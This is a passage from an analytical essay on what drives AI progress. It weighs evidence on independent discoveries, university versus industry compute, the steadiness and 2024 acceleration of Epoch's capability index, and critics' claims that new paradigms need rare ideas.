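Another problem with the comparison is that there is no rate for physics either. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, developed the method that Huang adapted. They read 80 highly cited physics papers that the method had flagged as likely multiples. Of these, 34 were independent discoveries and 30 were cases in which the same authors had published one finding in two papers. This shows that the method can find real multiples among famous papers, but not how common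 multiples are. In one of their examples, two teams announced the same new particle on the same day in November 1974. That pair would have failed Huang's final check because the papers cited each other.

Another approach suggests that AI researchers duplicate each other's ideas much more often. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 neural network features that were each invented three to five times by different groups. They include attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and gating, which controls how much information passes through. Under a stricter rule that counts inventions as separate only if they have different applications and no shared authors, attention and gating still have four origins each.

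Spiro included only features that had been invented at least three times, so the list cannot show what share of features are multiples. The stricter rule is not a good test of independence either, because a computer vision researcher who read about attention in a translation paper and adapted it would satisfy the rule without having discovered it independently.

### Knowledge, people or compute?

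The cases point to prior knowledge more clearly than to any other input. The two VAE groups needed little compute, but both built on the same recent research. Evidence from scientists who lost access to each other's work also supports this. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and Clancy describes how the two sides' research topics grew steadily less similar. If each side had been bound to make the same discoveries on its own, their topics should have stayed similar. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed methods that remained unknown in the United States for decades, even though both countries had many excellent mathematicians.

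The number of people searching probably matters too. The proteins that looked most important in advance attracted the most teams, and ideas with more searchers should have more discoverers. But this evidence shows where researchers chose to work, not what happens when a field hires more of them. Measuring λ would also require the number of people who searched and failed, which Merton found was missing.

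Compute is the hardest input to judge from independent discoveries. Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably had to wait for strong pretrained models, which take a lot of compute. Once several companies had such models, several could make the same advance. However, they all learned of o1 at about the same time, so we cannot use the timing of R1 and Kimi k1.5 to separate the effect of compute from the effect of OpenAI's example. A stronger test would be a case where companies with similar models found the same method before any of them had revealed it.

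Independent discoveries of the same idea may become more common as companies publish less, because each company has longer to find an idea before it hears about a rival's success. They would also be harder for outsiders to see. The best evidence would be dated internal research notes, which companies could compare years later without revealing anything of commercial value.

Even good evidence of this kind would mostly concern ideas that looked promising beforehand. Clancy argues that the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people look for them. Multi-query attention, which became important only as models grew, might have been one of these. If its inventor had dropped it, other researchers would probably have found something similar eventually, but nobody can tell from the record how long that would have taken.

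## What does the compute gap between universities and companies show?

In the same week of 2024, Princeton University announced plans to buy 300 H100 chips and Meta announced plans to buy 350,000. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), the source of this comparison, still ranks Princeton among the universities with the most computing power. Leadership in AI moved from universities to companies as this gap opened, and a common argument is that compute must therefore drive progress.

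### How far leadership has moved

Until 2014, universities produced more notable models each year than companies did. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories made around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams of only company researchers made around 81% of them in 2022.

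A 2023 paper in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured size by parameters instead and found a similar result. According to Eastwood in *Study*, the paper found that 96% of each year's largest models now come from industry, and that industry's models are on average 29 times as large as academic ones. In the newest count, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that companies made 87 of the 95 notable models Epoch AI recorded for 2025, universities made one, and the two made five together.

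Some of this gap comes from the definition of "notable". Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* lists Epoch's criteria, under which a model can qualify by having a million monthly users or costing more than a million dollars to train. Few university projects will meet either criterion. Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that were notable only for their use, but then selected those with the most compute, so their sample, like any list of the largest models, mainly shows who can pay for large training runs.

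The figures are therefore good evidence about the first layer of the production model, in which training compute and existing methods produce capability. They are much weaker evidence about the second layer, in which research effort improves the methods, because a company could make all the best models by scaling up algorithms that universities had invented.

### Counting papers instead of models

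Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, and companies produced 11%. Most of those papers have little to do with frontier models, so a narrower count is more useful. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted papers at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They assigned each paper to its senior author's institution and found 4,851 from academia and 1,425 from industry. The average university on their list had about eight papers, and the average company had about nine.

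Companies keep much of their research secret, so all such counts miss part of their output. If universities publish everything and companies publish less than 29% of their results, the companies in this sample made more discoveries than the universities. Nobody outside the companies knows the true percentage. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and nearly all of the 95 came from companies. Secrecy may also explain why industry's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, so the fall is not good evidence that companies had run out of ideas.

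Universities and companies also publish different kinds of work. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 years of articles. Industry teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and several times more likely to produce a state-of-the-art model. Academic teams were several times more likely to write papers that were unconventional for the field. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

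One interpretation is that universities try unusual ideas and companies make the promising ones work at scale. But a record score often requires a large training run and attracts citations by itself, so industry's advantage may again reflect training compute rather than better ideas. A paper can also be unconventional without being useful.

### Do papers with more compute have more influence?

Comparing papers avoids some of these problems because it includes well-equipped and poorly equipped groups from both universities and companies. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues used a language model to extract the hardware reported in 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing. For 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of reported computing power, but only 27%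 to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards.

After adjustment for year, conference, topic, team size and number of organizations, a paper with ten times the computing power ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. Computing power explained less than half a percent of the variation in rank. In two other versions of the analysis, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with roughly 19% and 61% more citations, or elasticities of about 0.07 and 0.21.

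These elasticities are low for an input that takes up most of an AI company's research budget. But Chen and colleagues measured how powerful the hardware was, not how long anyone used it. A paper that needed eight chips for an hour counts the same as one that needed them for three months, and such errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. Another error likely makes it look stronger, since groups with more chips may also have better researchers. But adjusting for the authors' and institutions' past records reduced the difference in rank only slightly, from 3.1 to 2.7 points.

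The bigger limitation is that the data mostly cover small amounts of compute. The median paper in 2025 reported computing power equal to four A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Comparing papers that used four chips with papers that used forty can't show how much a company gains from its ten-thousandth chip.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to be cited more. Their evidence is more limited, because only 16.5% of the papers gave the number of chips. When the researchers surveyed authors, they found that 46% of the 140 papers they could check had used more chips than reported, often for experiments left out of the published version. The two studies also disagree about what matters. Hao and colleagues found that total computing power predicted citations better than the number of chips, which was only modestly linked to them, whereas Chen and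 colleagues found that the number of chips was more consistently related to influence than the use of newer chips.

### Do researchers feel short of compute?

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, which received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Academics reported spending less than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). For their most significant project, 90% of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy more or better compute.

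The answer about budgets is the most informative for a production function. A research group that wants to spend its next dollar on people presumably expects more research from it than from a dollar spent on chips. This fairly describes an ordinary AI group in 2022, but OpenAI and Anthropic have made quite different choices.

The survey is weak evidence about the compute gap, though. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the researchers' contact lists responded. An hour on a slow, old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one, and academics may well have had the older chips. The highest answer available was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", while Epoch AI's estimates imply that the final training run of GPT-4.5 took at least 86 million. The sample may have included hardly anyone who worked at that scale.

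People also choose projects that suit their equipment. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Someone who has given up on pretraining large models will not report abandoning a project for lack of chips. Respondents who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting enough of it, especially the academics among them.

### Frontier methods from outside the largest companies

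Several methods in current models came from people with few chips. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo published FlashAttention. The usual way of calculating attention produced a large table comparing every token with every other, and chips spent much of their time moving that table in and out of memory. FlashAttention does the calculation in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory and gets the same answer. The team trained versions of GPT-2 on eight A100 chips to test it. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, now includes it.

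Direct preference optimization (DPO) came from Stanford a year later. To make a model give answers that people like, companies used to train a second model to predict human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to raise the first model's predicted score. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proved that, for a standard version of this problem, a developer can take pairs of answers and directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without training a second model or using reinforcement learning. They tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In 2024, Meta used it to train Llama 3, whose largest version had 405 billion.

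The Muon optimizer followed a similar path. Keller Jordan introduced it in the nanoGPT speedrun, and in 2025 Moonshot AI used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

These inventors still depended on other people's compute. The DPO team started from pretrained models released by OpenAI and the research group EleutherAI. This has become the normal way for academics to work. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Only 13% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample were about pretraining. A complete production function would count the compute used to train released models as an input to academic research, even though universities never paid for it. If companies stopped releasing models, academic output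 could fall even if universities owned as much compute as before.

A list of academic successes has the same flaw as a list of independent discoveries, because it leaves out everything that came from elsewhere. The seven innovations that Sanderson and colleagues classified are a fairer sample because they were not chosen by origin.

| Innovation | Helps mainly large models? | Origin of the best-known version |
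|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | Google, 2017 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Yes | Google, 2017, from a 1991 academic idea |
| Sparse attention | Yes | OpenAI, 2019 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | Google, 2019 |
| Layer normalization | No | University of Toronto, 2016 |
| Rotary embeddings | No | Zhuiyi Technology, a small Chinese company, 2021 |
| FlashAttention | No | Stanford and Buffalo, 2022 |

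The four innovations that help mainly in large models all came from Google or OpenAI, and the other three came from elsewhere. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if access to large models helps people find, or at least care about, ways to improve them. The pattern is better evidence for the importance of compute than any count of notable models.

But the Transformer doesn't fit that explanation well. Google spent less than $1,000 to build the first one, according to Klyman and colleagues, and many universities could probably have afforded that and the failed experiments too. So the most valuable innovation on the list came from a company probably more because of the people working there than because of the number of chips.

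### What moved along with the compute

Companies gained several advantages over universities at once. The average American computer science professor earns $113,000 a year, while a research scientist at a company such as Meta earns $335,000. In 2011, new PhDs in AI were as likely to go to universities as to companies, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose companies. Companies also have data from their users and full-time engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, while a university project often has one doctoral student or a small team.

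When researchers move from universities to companies, it is easy to credit computing power with work that depended on the researchers. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet in 2012 using two graphics cards, and Google hired all three the following year. A comparison of institutions would count their later discoveries for Google and might attribute them to its data centers, although the researchers had shown their ability before they joined.

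Marginal Revolution's *Is AI centralizing research influence?* (2020) quotes the abstract of a study by Ahmed and Wahed, who examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after 2012, large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities both increased their presence in AI research, while universities ranked 201 to 500 lost ground. Top universities have more chips than lower-ranked ones, but far fewer than the firms. They also have stronger students and more joint projects with companies, which could explain their gains just as well as the chips could.

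Adjusting for talent would not fully solve the problem, because some researchers join companies to get compute. If compute attracts good researchers who then make discoveries, part of its benefit comes through talent, and the adjustment would remove that part from the estimate. Progress can also lead to more compute, since companies bought far more chips after deep learning had begun to work.

### What would a clean test look like?

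A clean test would give similar researchers different amounts of compute for reasons unrelated to their ability. An American program called XSEDE, which gave academics time on supercomputers, came close to doing this. A committee recommended an amount of compute for each project, and the program then used a formula to cut every recommendation because demand exceeded supply. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, used these cuts to study 711 projects. Researchers who received 10% more compute published 15% more papers and moved toward newer and less popular topics. Their papers had fewer citations but appeared in equally good journals.

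This implies an elasticity of about 1.5, which can hold only for small changes, since otherwise a grant ten times as large would produce about 30 times as many papers. The estimate also applies to scientific computing in general. The benefits seem to differ between fields. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) found that local supercomputers made universities more efficient at research in chemistry and physics but not in computer science. That was before deep learning dominated computer science, so the result for that field may have changed.

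An older natural experiment helps explain why fields differ. American universities installed their first computers at different times between 1950 and 1970, partly because some had to wait for a donation or a grant. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) compared 184 of these universities in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*. In the physical and social sciences, publications rose after a computer arrived by about 31% in subfields that had relied heavily on calculation by hand and by 17% in subfields that had done little of it. Compute helped most where researchers already knew what they wanted to calculate. Neural network researchers were in that position for decades before 2012, but it is less clear that AI researchers are today.

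Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets at random. A funder could do this with 100 qualified academic teams. For two years, 50 teams chosen by lot would get 8 H100s each, and the other 50 would get 80 each. Pay, staff and data would stay the same. Because papers and citations are poor measures of progress, an independent group would retest every claimed improvement and record how much training compute it saves.

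Suppose a team with eight chips finds an average of one useful improvement in two years. If the elasticity of discoveries with respect to compute is 0.3, the larger grants would raise the total from about 50 to about 100, a difference far too big to be chance. If the elasticity is 0.1, the total would rise only to about 63, which could easily be chance. At $2 per chip-hour, the trial would cost roughly $150 million, compared with the $2.25 billion proposed for the National AI Research Resource, a public computing program for American researchers.

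In each group, the funder could also give half the teams two experienced engineers each. If the extra chips helped only those teams, compute and engineering skill would be strong complements, and cheap chips alone would do little for universities. The trial would still cover only a small part of the gap, because 80 H100s is a modest allocation at a leading company. Measuring the return to the next ten thousand chips would take an experiment inside such a company.

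## Is the record of AI progress steady enough to fit the model?

If AI progress depended on a few great ideas arriving at random, the best models should improve in jumps separated by long flat periods. Many small improvements would instead average out to a fairly smooth trend. Forecasters therefore point to steady trends as evidence that progress comes from inputs such as compute and staff, which have also grown steadily.

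The recent trend is smooth. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Thirteen models set a record between then and June 2026, and none was more than 2.2 points from the line, which is about eight weeks of progress.

The variation around the line gives a rough estimate of how many discoveries produced it. In the four half-years from September 2024, the record rose by 6.0, 7.3, 8.6 and 3.9 points, an average of 6.5 with a typical deviation of about 2. If n equally valuable discoveries arrive in an average half-year, chance makes the gain vary by about 6.5/√n points. One discovery per half-year would give a variation of 6.5 points, so a variation of 2 suggests about ten, although four half-years are very little data.

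But a smooth index is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, and the record takes the best model from any company, and both steps reduce irregularities. Small deviations can also matter. With the slope of 6.5 points used earlier, a deviation of 2.2 points corresponds to a 40% difference in effective compute.

Companies can also take years to exploit a single discovery. This entire straight line came after OpenAI learned to train models to reason at length. If companies then scaled up that method gradually, one rare idea could have produced two years of steady progress.

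### Fifty years of papers, patents and benchmarks

Douglas and Verstyuk looked for a steady relationship over a much longer period. They predict AI output, Y, with a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = c·K^0.2·L^0.8

K is the computing capital of the United States, measured in operations per second. They calculate it from yearly investment in computers and the price of computation, allowing for old machines wearing out. L is the number of American computer scientists and systems analysts. The exponents are the elasticities they took from research organizations' payroll data, in this case for 2017.

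They fitted only the constant c, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope. The table gives R², the share of the variation in each measure that the equation accounts for.

| Measure of output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Computer chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of many benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modeling benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
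| Image classification benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

This is a harder test than an ordinary fit, because Douglas and Verstyuk could not adjust the exponents to match the results. But they did have to choose an industry. For the whole American economy, capital's share is 0.45. With that exponent, computing capital that doubles every two years would on its own double output every 4.4 years instead of every ten. That would be much too fast to match papers and patents, but closer to the benchmarks.

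Even with 0.2, the curve is somewhat too steep for papers and patents, which mostly lie above it in the early years and below it in the last decade. It is too shallow for the benchmarks. Some benchmarks also have a maximum score, so their scores cannot keep growing at any constant rate, and the index that combines many benchmarks rises partly because researchers keep adding new tests.

Douglas and Verstyuk report that the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when research stalled and funding fell, do not stand out from their curve. This only weakly supports the model. They have only one observation per decade before 2000, so a slump of a few years could easily fall between two data points. Their input data also cover all American computing, which kept growing while AI lost funding. If AI research did continue at its usual pace with less money, that would be evidence against the claim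 that inputs drive progress.

### The acceleration of 2024

The ECI has a clearer break in its trend. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, meeting at a single date, to the scores of models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting date was April 8, 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 8.3 points to 15.5, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration. The estimate uses 17 record-setting models, and the 90% interval for the speedup runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Time horizons measured by the evaluation group METR also grew faster, by 40%, from October 2024.

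The April date is a little puzzling because reasoning models arrived five months later. The likely explanation is that Epoch required the two lines to meet, which can make a sudden jump followed by faster growth look like a smooth bend that began months earlier. Epoch's later analysis fits separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other in September 2024, and the two would cross in February 2024 if extended backward.

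Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted later data. Three of four measures had accelerated: the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three, but on each measure several gradually accelerating curves did about as well, so it is still unclear how sudden the change was.

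Comparing two DeepSeek models helps test whether progress came from a new method or more input. DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by training its V3 model further. Epoch's estimates imply that this took only about 18% more training compute, which would normally add about 1 point to the ECI. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points, so most of the gain must have come from something other than additional training compute. Part of it may have come from inference, since R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

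A shift in inputs toward reinforcement learning better explains the faster growth that followed. Reinforcement learning started with very little compute, so companies could increase that compute rapidly without greatly raising the total. For example, Epoch assumes that xAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, with the same amount of pretraining. Such growth slows once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute.

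So the break probably involved both a new method and a rapid increase in the compute used for it. A production model can describe this afterward as a jump in A and a new use of compute, but nobody could have predicted the date from the growth of chips and staff. The jump was modest, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The steeper slope matters more, because it adds almost 8 extra points every year.

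### The scores of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and the ECI record is now 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, extended to that date, gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The new score is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of that interval.

Some of the difference may come from a change in the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the ECI's statistical method on November 4, five days before the release. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, but Epoch's September data gave it 126. If the new method changed an old model's score by 4 points, it may also have changed the scores of the newest models. For a fair comparison, Epoch would need to refit the trend with the new method.

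The mix of benchmarks also affects a model's index score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. This 6-point gap is as large as the November surprise, so a company might gain several points by concentrating on subjects that the index covers heavily.

Greater use of inference compute is another possible cause. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that, on a different index, Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens, almost four times as many as the median model, and took an average of 45 minutes per task. That comparison is with competing models, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 used more tokens than its predecessor. But companies can run more inference than before. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, considerably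 faster than the stock of computing power.

There is less evidence that one company had a secret idea. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI by November 17 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A rival would probably have needed longer than that to discover and copy a new training method. Both companies may have found the same idea earlier, but a shared increase in compute, data or inference is a simpler explanation. It may also be that nothing unusual happened, since about one new record in ten should fall outside a 90% interval anyway.

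### When every input grows together

Even if the trend were perfectly steady, a researcher who found that A grew along with research effort could not tell whether effort caused the growth, because compute and staff have grown together over time.

Suppose that in two imaginary worlds, research effort doubles every year for five years and then stops growing. In the first, effort drives progress through the usual law, with λ and β both equal to 1. In the second, A doubles every year regardless of effort.

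| Year | Research effort | A if effort drives progress | A if progress depends only on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 54 | 64 |
| 7 | 32 | 76 | 128 |
| 8 | 32 | 99 | 256 |

The two worlds have identical histories up to year 5, so no statistical method could tell them apart using data from those years. By year 8, A is 2.6 times as high in the world where progress depends only on time as in the other. The choice between the two explanations therefore matters mainly for forecasts in which compute growth slows.

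Ordinary fluctuations in the growth of real inputs help very little. If effort in the first world were 50% above its trend for all of year 5, A would end that year 25% higher. That is a difference of about 1.5 ECI points, which is less than the distance between some record models and Epoch's line.

Forecasters would also take time to notice a complete halt in the growth of effort. If training compute is the same whether or not effort keeps growing, the difference in A amounts to about 1 ECI point after one year, 3 after two and 6 after three. A new record can fall 3 or 4 points below Epoch's line without being surprising, so forecasters would need about two years to see the difference clearly.

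This problem badly affects Douglas and Verstyuk's long record. Nearly all the growth in their computing capital comes from the steady fall in the price of computation, so replacing computing capital with the calendar year in the equation would produce much the same curve. They acknowledge that research productivity may have been growing exponentially by itself, and that several decades of yearly data, in which each year resembles the last, are a small sample.

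AI progress may also cause the inputs to grow. Managers who see AI improving hire more researchers and buy more chips, so effort would grow along with A even if effort contributed nothing to A. Douglas and Verstyuk took their exponents from payroll data partly because this feedback would have biased exponents fitted to the output. Using payroll data avoids that bias, but it doesn't prove that the inputs caused the output.

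### Observations that would separate the explanations

The best evidence would come from a large change in research effort unrelated to recent progress, such as a sudden shortage of chips. If A kept growing at its old rate for several years while research effort stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against the law. If A's growth instead slowed as the law predicts, the explanation based on time alone would fail. Random compute budgets, like those Ho and Whitfill propose, would create such changes deliberately.

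Companies whose inputs grow at different rates could provide a similar test. Suppose an export control halves one company's supply of chips while its rivals keep expanding theirs. If effort matters, that company should discover fewer improvements. But it can copy published ideas, so researchers would have to count its own discoveries rather than compare model scores.

The order of events can help detect reverse causation. If companies increase experimental compute first and efficiency improves several months later, that suggests effort is the cause. If spending rises only after a successful model, investors are probably responding to progress. Yearly totals are too coarse to show this order, but companies have monthly records of their experiments.

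Another approach is to compare subjects that received different amounts of effort over the same period. Epoch's fourth measure, based on a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML, is a small example. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch thinks companies have not focused on training for such conditions. WeirdML scores continued along a single straight line, while mathematics and the other measures accelerated.

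We would expect this difference if progress depends on effort, because the subjects that companies worked on hardest should speed up most. It would have no obvious explanation if progress depended only on time. However, mathematics and programming are also unusually easy to improve with reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so we could have missed a modest acceleration. A stronger test would compare many subjects in which answers are equally easy to check but companies have invested very different amounts.

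## Do some advances need rare ideas that more inputs cannot buy?

Almost all recent AI progress comes from training large neural networks on text and then improving them with reinforcement learning. Several prominent researchers think these methods will fall short, and that the next big advance needs an idea that companies can't get just by hiring more people or buying more chips. If they are right, the law of algorithmic progress could fit the past decade well and still fail in the next one.

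### The critics

Ilya Sutskever co-invented AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist until he left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because adding data and compute reliably improved models, so the investment carried little risk. He now expects a return to research. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make models different but would not transform them.

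Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalize much worse than people. He compares them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice. He thinks a classmate who does really well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career.

He describes ideas as one bottleneck and the compute and engineering needed to test them as another. In the 1990s, he said, researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too small to test them convincingly. Today compute is plentiful, but everyone is doing the same thing, so there are "more companies than ideas". He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. A few days later, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

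In July 2026 Safe Superintelligence (SSI) made a deal with Nvidia that will increase its compute about tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that SSI had raised more than $7 billion but had not released a notable model or paper. Sutskever said the company had research "worthy of scaling up". So even a leading advocate of the view that progress depends on new ideas wants far more compute once he has an idea to test.

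Other critics doubt current methods for different reasons. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods able to use ever more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Forecasters often cite the essay to support scaling, but in 2025 Sutton argued that language models are the wrong foundation because they imitate what people have written instead of learning continuously from their own experience. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, and designed the ARC puzzles to measure it. By his definition, a high score that comes from training on huge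 numbers of similar tasks is weak evidence of intelligence.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes predicts that a later AI paradigm will not get its abilities from training data and will need very little compute to reach human-level intelligence.

The most direct attack on compute-based forecasts is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue between its author and several forecasters. One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. He expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second by then, and they did in 2008. Human-level AI did not arrive, because nobody knew how to build it with that much compute.

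### Can a production function survive a new paradigm?

Yudkowsky argues that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Bio Anchors, the report he mainly criticizes, accounts for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. He objects that researchers will switch to a different method that uses compute in a different way, rather than use today's method more efficiently.

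He suggests a historical test. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, a model without Transformers or anything else invented after 2017 should match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute. He suspects it could not, and later evidence supports him. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about 8.5 doublings of efficiency, a factor of roughly 360, to the Transformer at the scale of 2023. The factor would be smaller at GPT-2's scale but still far above two.

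A function fitted to one paradigm can also give a badly wrong estimate of the returns to compute in the next. The best entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models. Yudkowsky explains that researchers then had no standard way to use far more compute to get a much better result. An economist who estimated the elasticity of AI progress with respect to compute in 2007, five years before AlexNet, would have found a low number.

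The best reply is that a forecast for the next few years only has to hold until the paradigm changes, and critics have not been good at predicting when it will change. Yudkowsky guessed that scaling up the GPT design would stop helping at about the level he expected of GPT-4. He looked partly right while OpenAI's loss on code barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but that loss has since fallen much faster. Reasoning models, the closest thing to a new paradigm since then, steepened the trend but left it recognizable.

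Bio Anchors has a mixed record. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A later post on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that most of the assumptions critics attacked have held up, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. The assumption about algorithms is one likely reason. Halving the compute needed every two and a half years gives a 16-fold gain in a decade, while tripling efficiency every year gives 59,000-fold.

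Yudkowsky deserves some credit here, because he thought the dates were too late and the figure for algorithms was little more than a guess. But a wrong growth rate is much easier to fix than a missing concept. Researchers have since roughly measured the rate, and anyone can put the new value into the same model.

So a change of paradigm is a serious problem for forecasts that reach decades ahead and a smaller one for the next two or three years. Byrnes's scenario is the hardest to answer because, if a new method needs hardly any compute or data, we can't use the present values of A, r and training compute to predict when it will arrive. As indirect support, he argues that people who try to do something in machine learning quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. On that view, most of the effort that companies spend on the core learning algorithm achieves little,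 and large gains have to come from doing something different. Byrnes does not consider the history of language models strong evidence either way. However, better data and reinforcement learning, which he counts separately from the core algorithm, have kept producing large gains inside the current paradigm, and this counts somewhat against his view.

### How long would we wait for one large idea?

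The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe account for most of the measured gain in efficiency up to 2023. This is the critics' best evidence that a few ideas matter more than all the rest. Inputs can still matter, though, because even rare and random discoveries can become more likely as more people work toward them.

Suppose that at today's level of effort an idea has a hazard of 10% a year, meaning that if researchers have not yet found it, they have about a 10% chance of finding it in the next year. If the hazard stays constant, the probability that the idea is still undiscovered after t years is e^(−0.1t), which falls to one half after 6.9 years.

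Now suppose that research effort triples every year and the hazard rises in proportion. The probability that nobody has found the idea becomes

exp[−0.1·(3^t − 1)/ln 3]

The median wait is now about two years. The table also shows two intermediate cases.

| Growth of effort | Response of the hazard | 10% chance by year | 50% chance by year | 90% chance by year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 1.1 | 6.9 | 23 |
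| 1.5-fold a year | Proportional to effort | 0.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 3-fold a year | Proportional to its square root | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 3-fold a year | Proportional to effort | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Even in the bottom row, nobody can predict the month in which the idea will arrive. A company that plans for two years could easily get it in eight months or in three years. But that range is much narrower than in the top row, where it runs from one year to 23. An advance can therefore depend on inputs and still be unpredictable, so the dispute is over whether more effort raises the chance of finding the idea in any given month.

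Sutskever gives a reason to think more inputs might not make rare ideas easier to find. He says scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone started to do the same thing. If total effort triples while the share that goes to unusual ideas falls by two-thirds, the chance of finding one in a given year stays the same. But when money for AI is plentiful, some of it also goes to people who disagree with the majority. Investors have given Sutskever's own company billions of dollars to look for an unusual idea.

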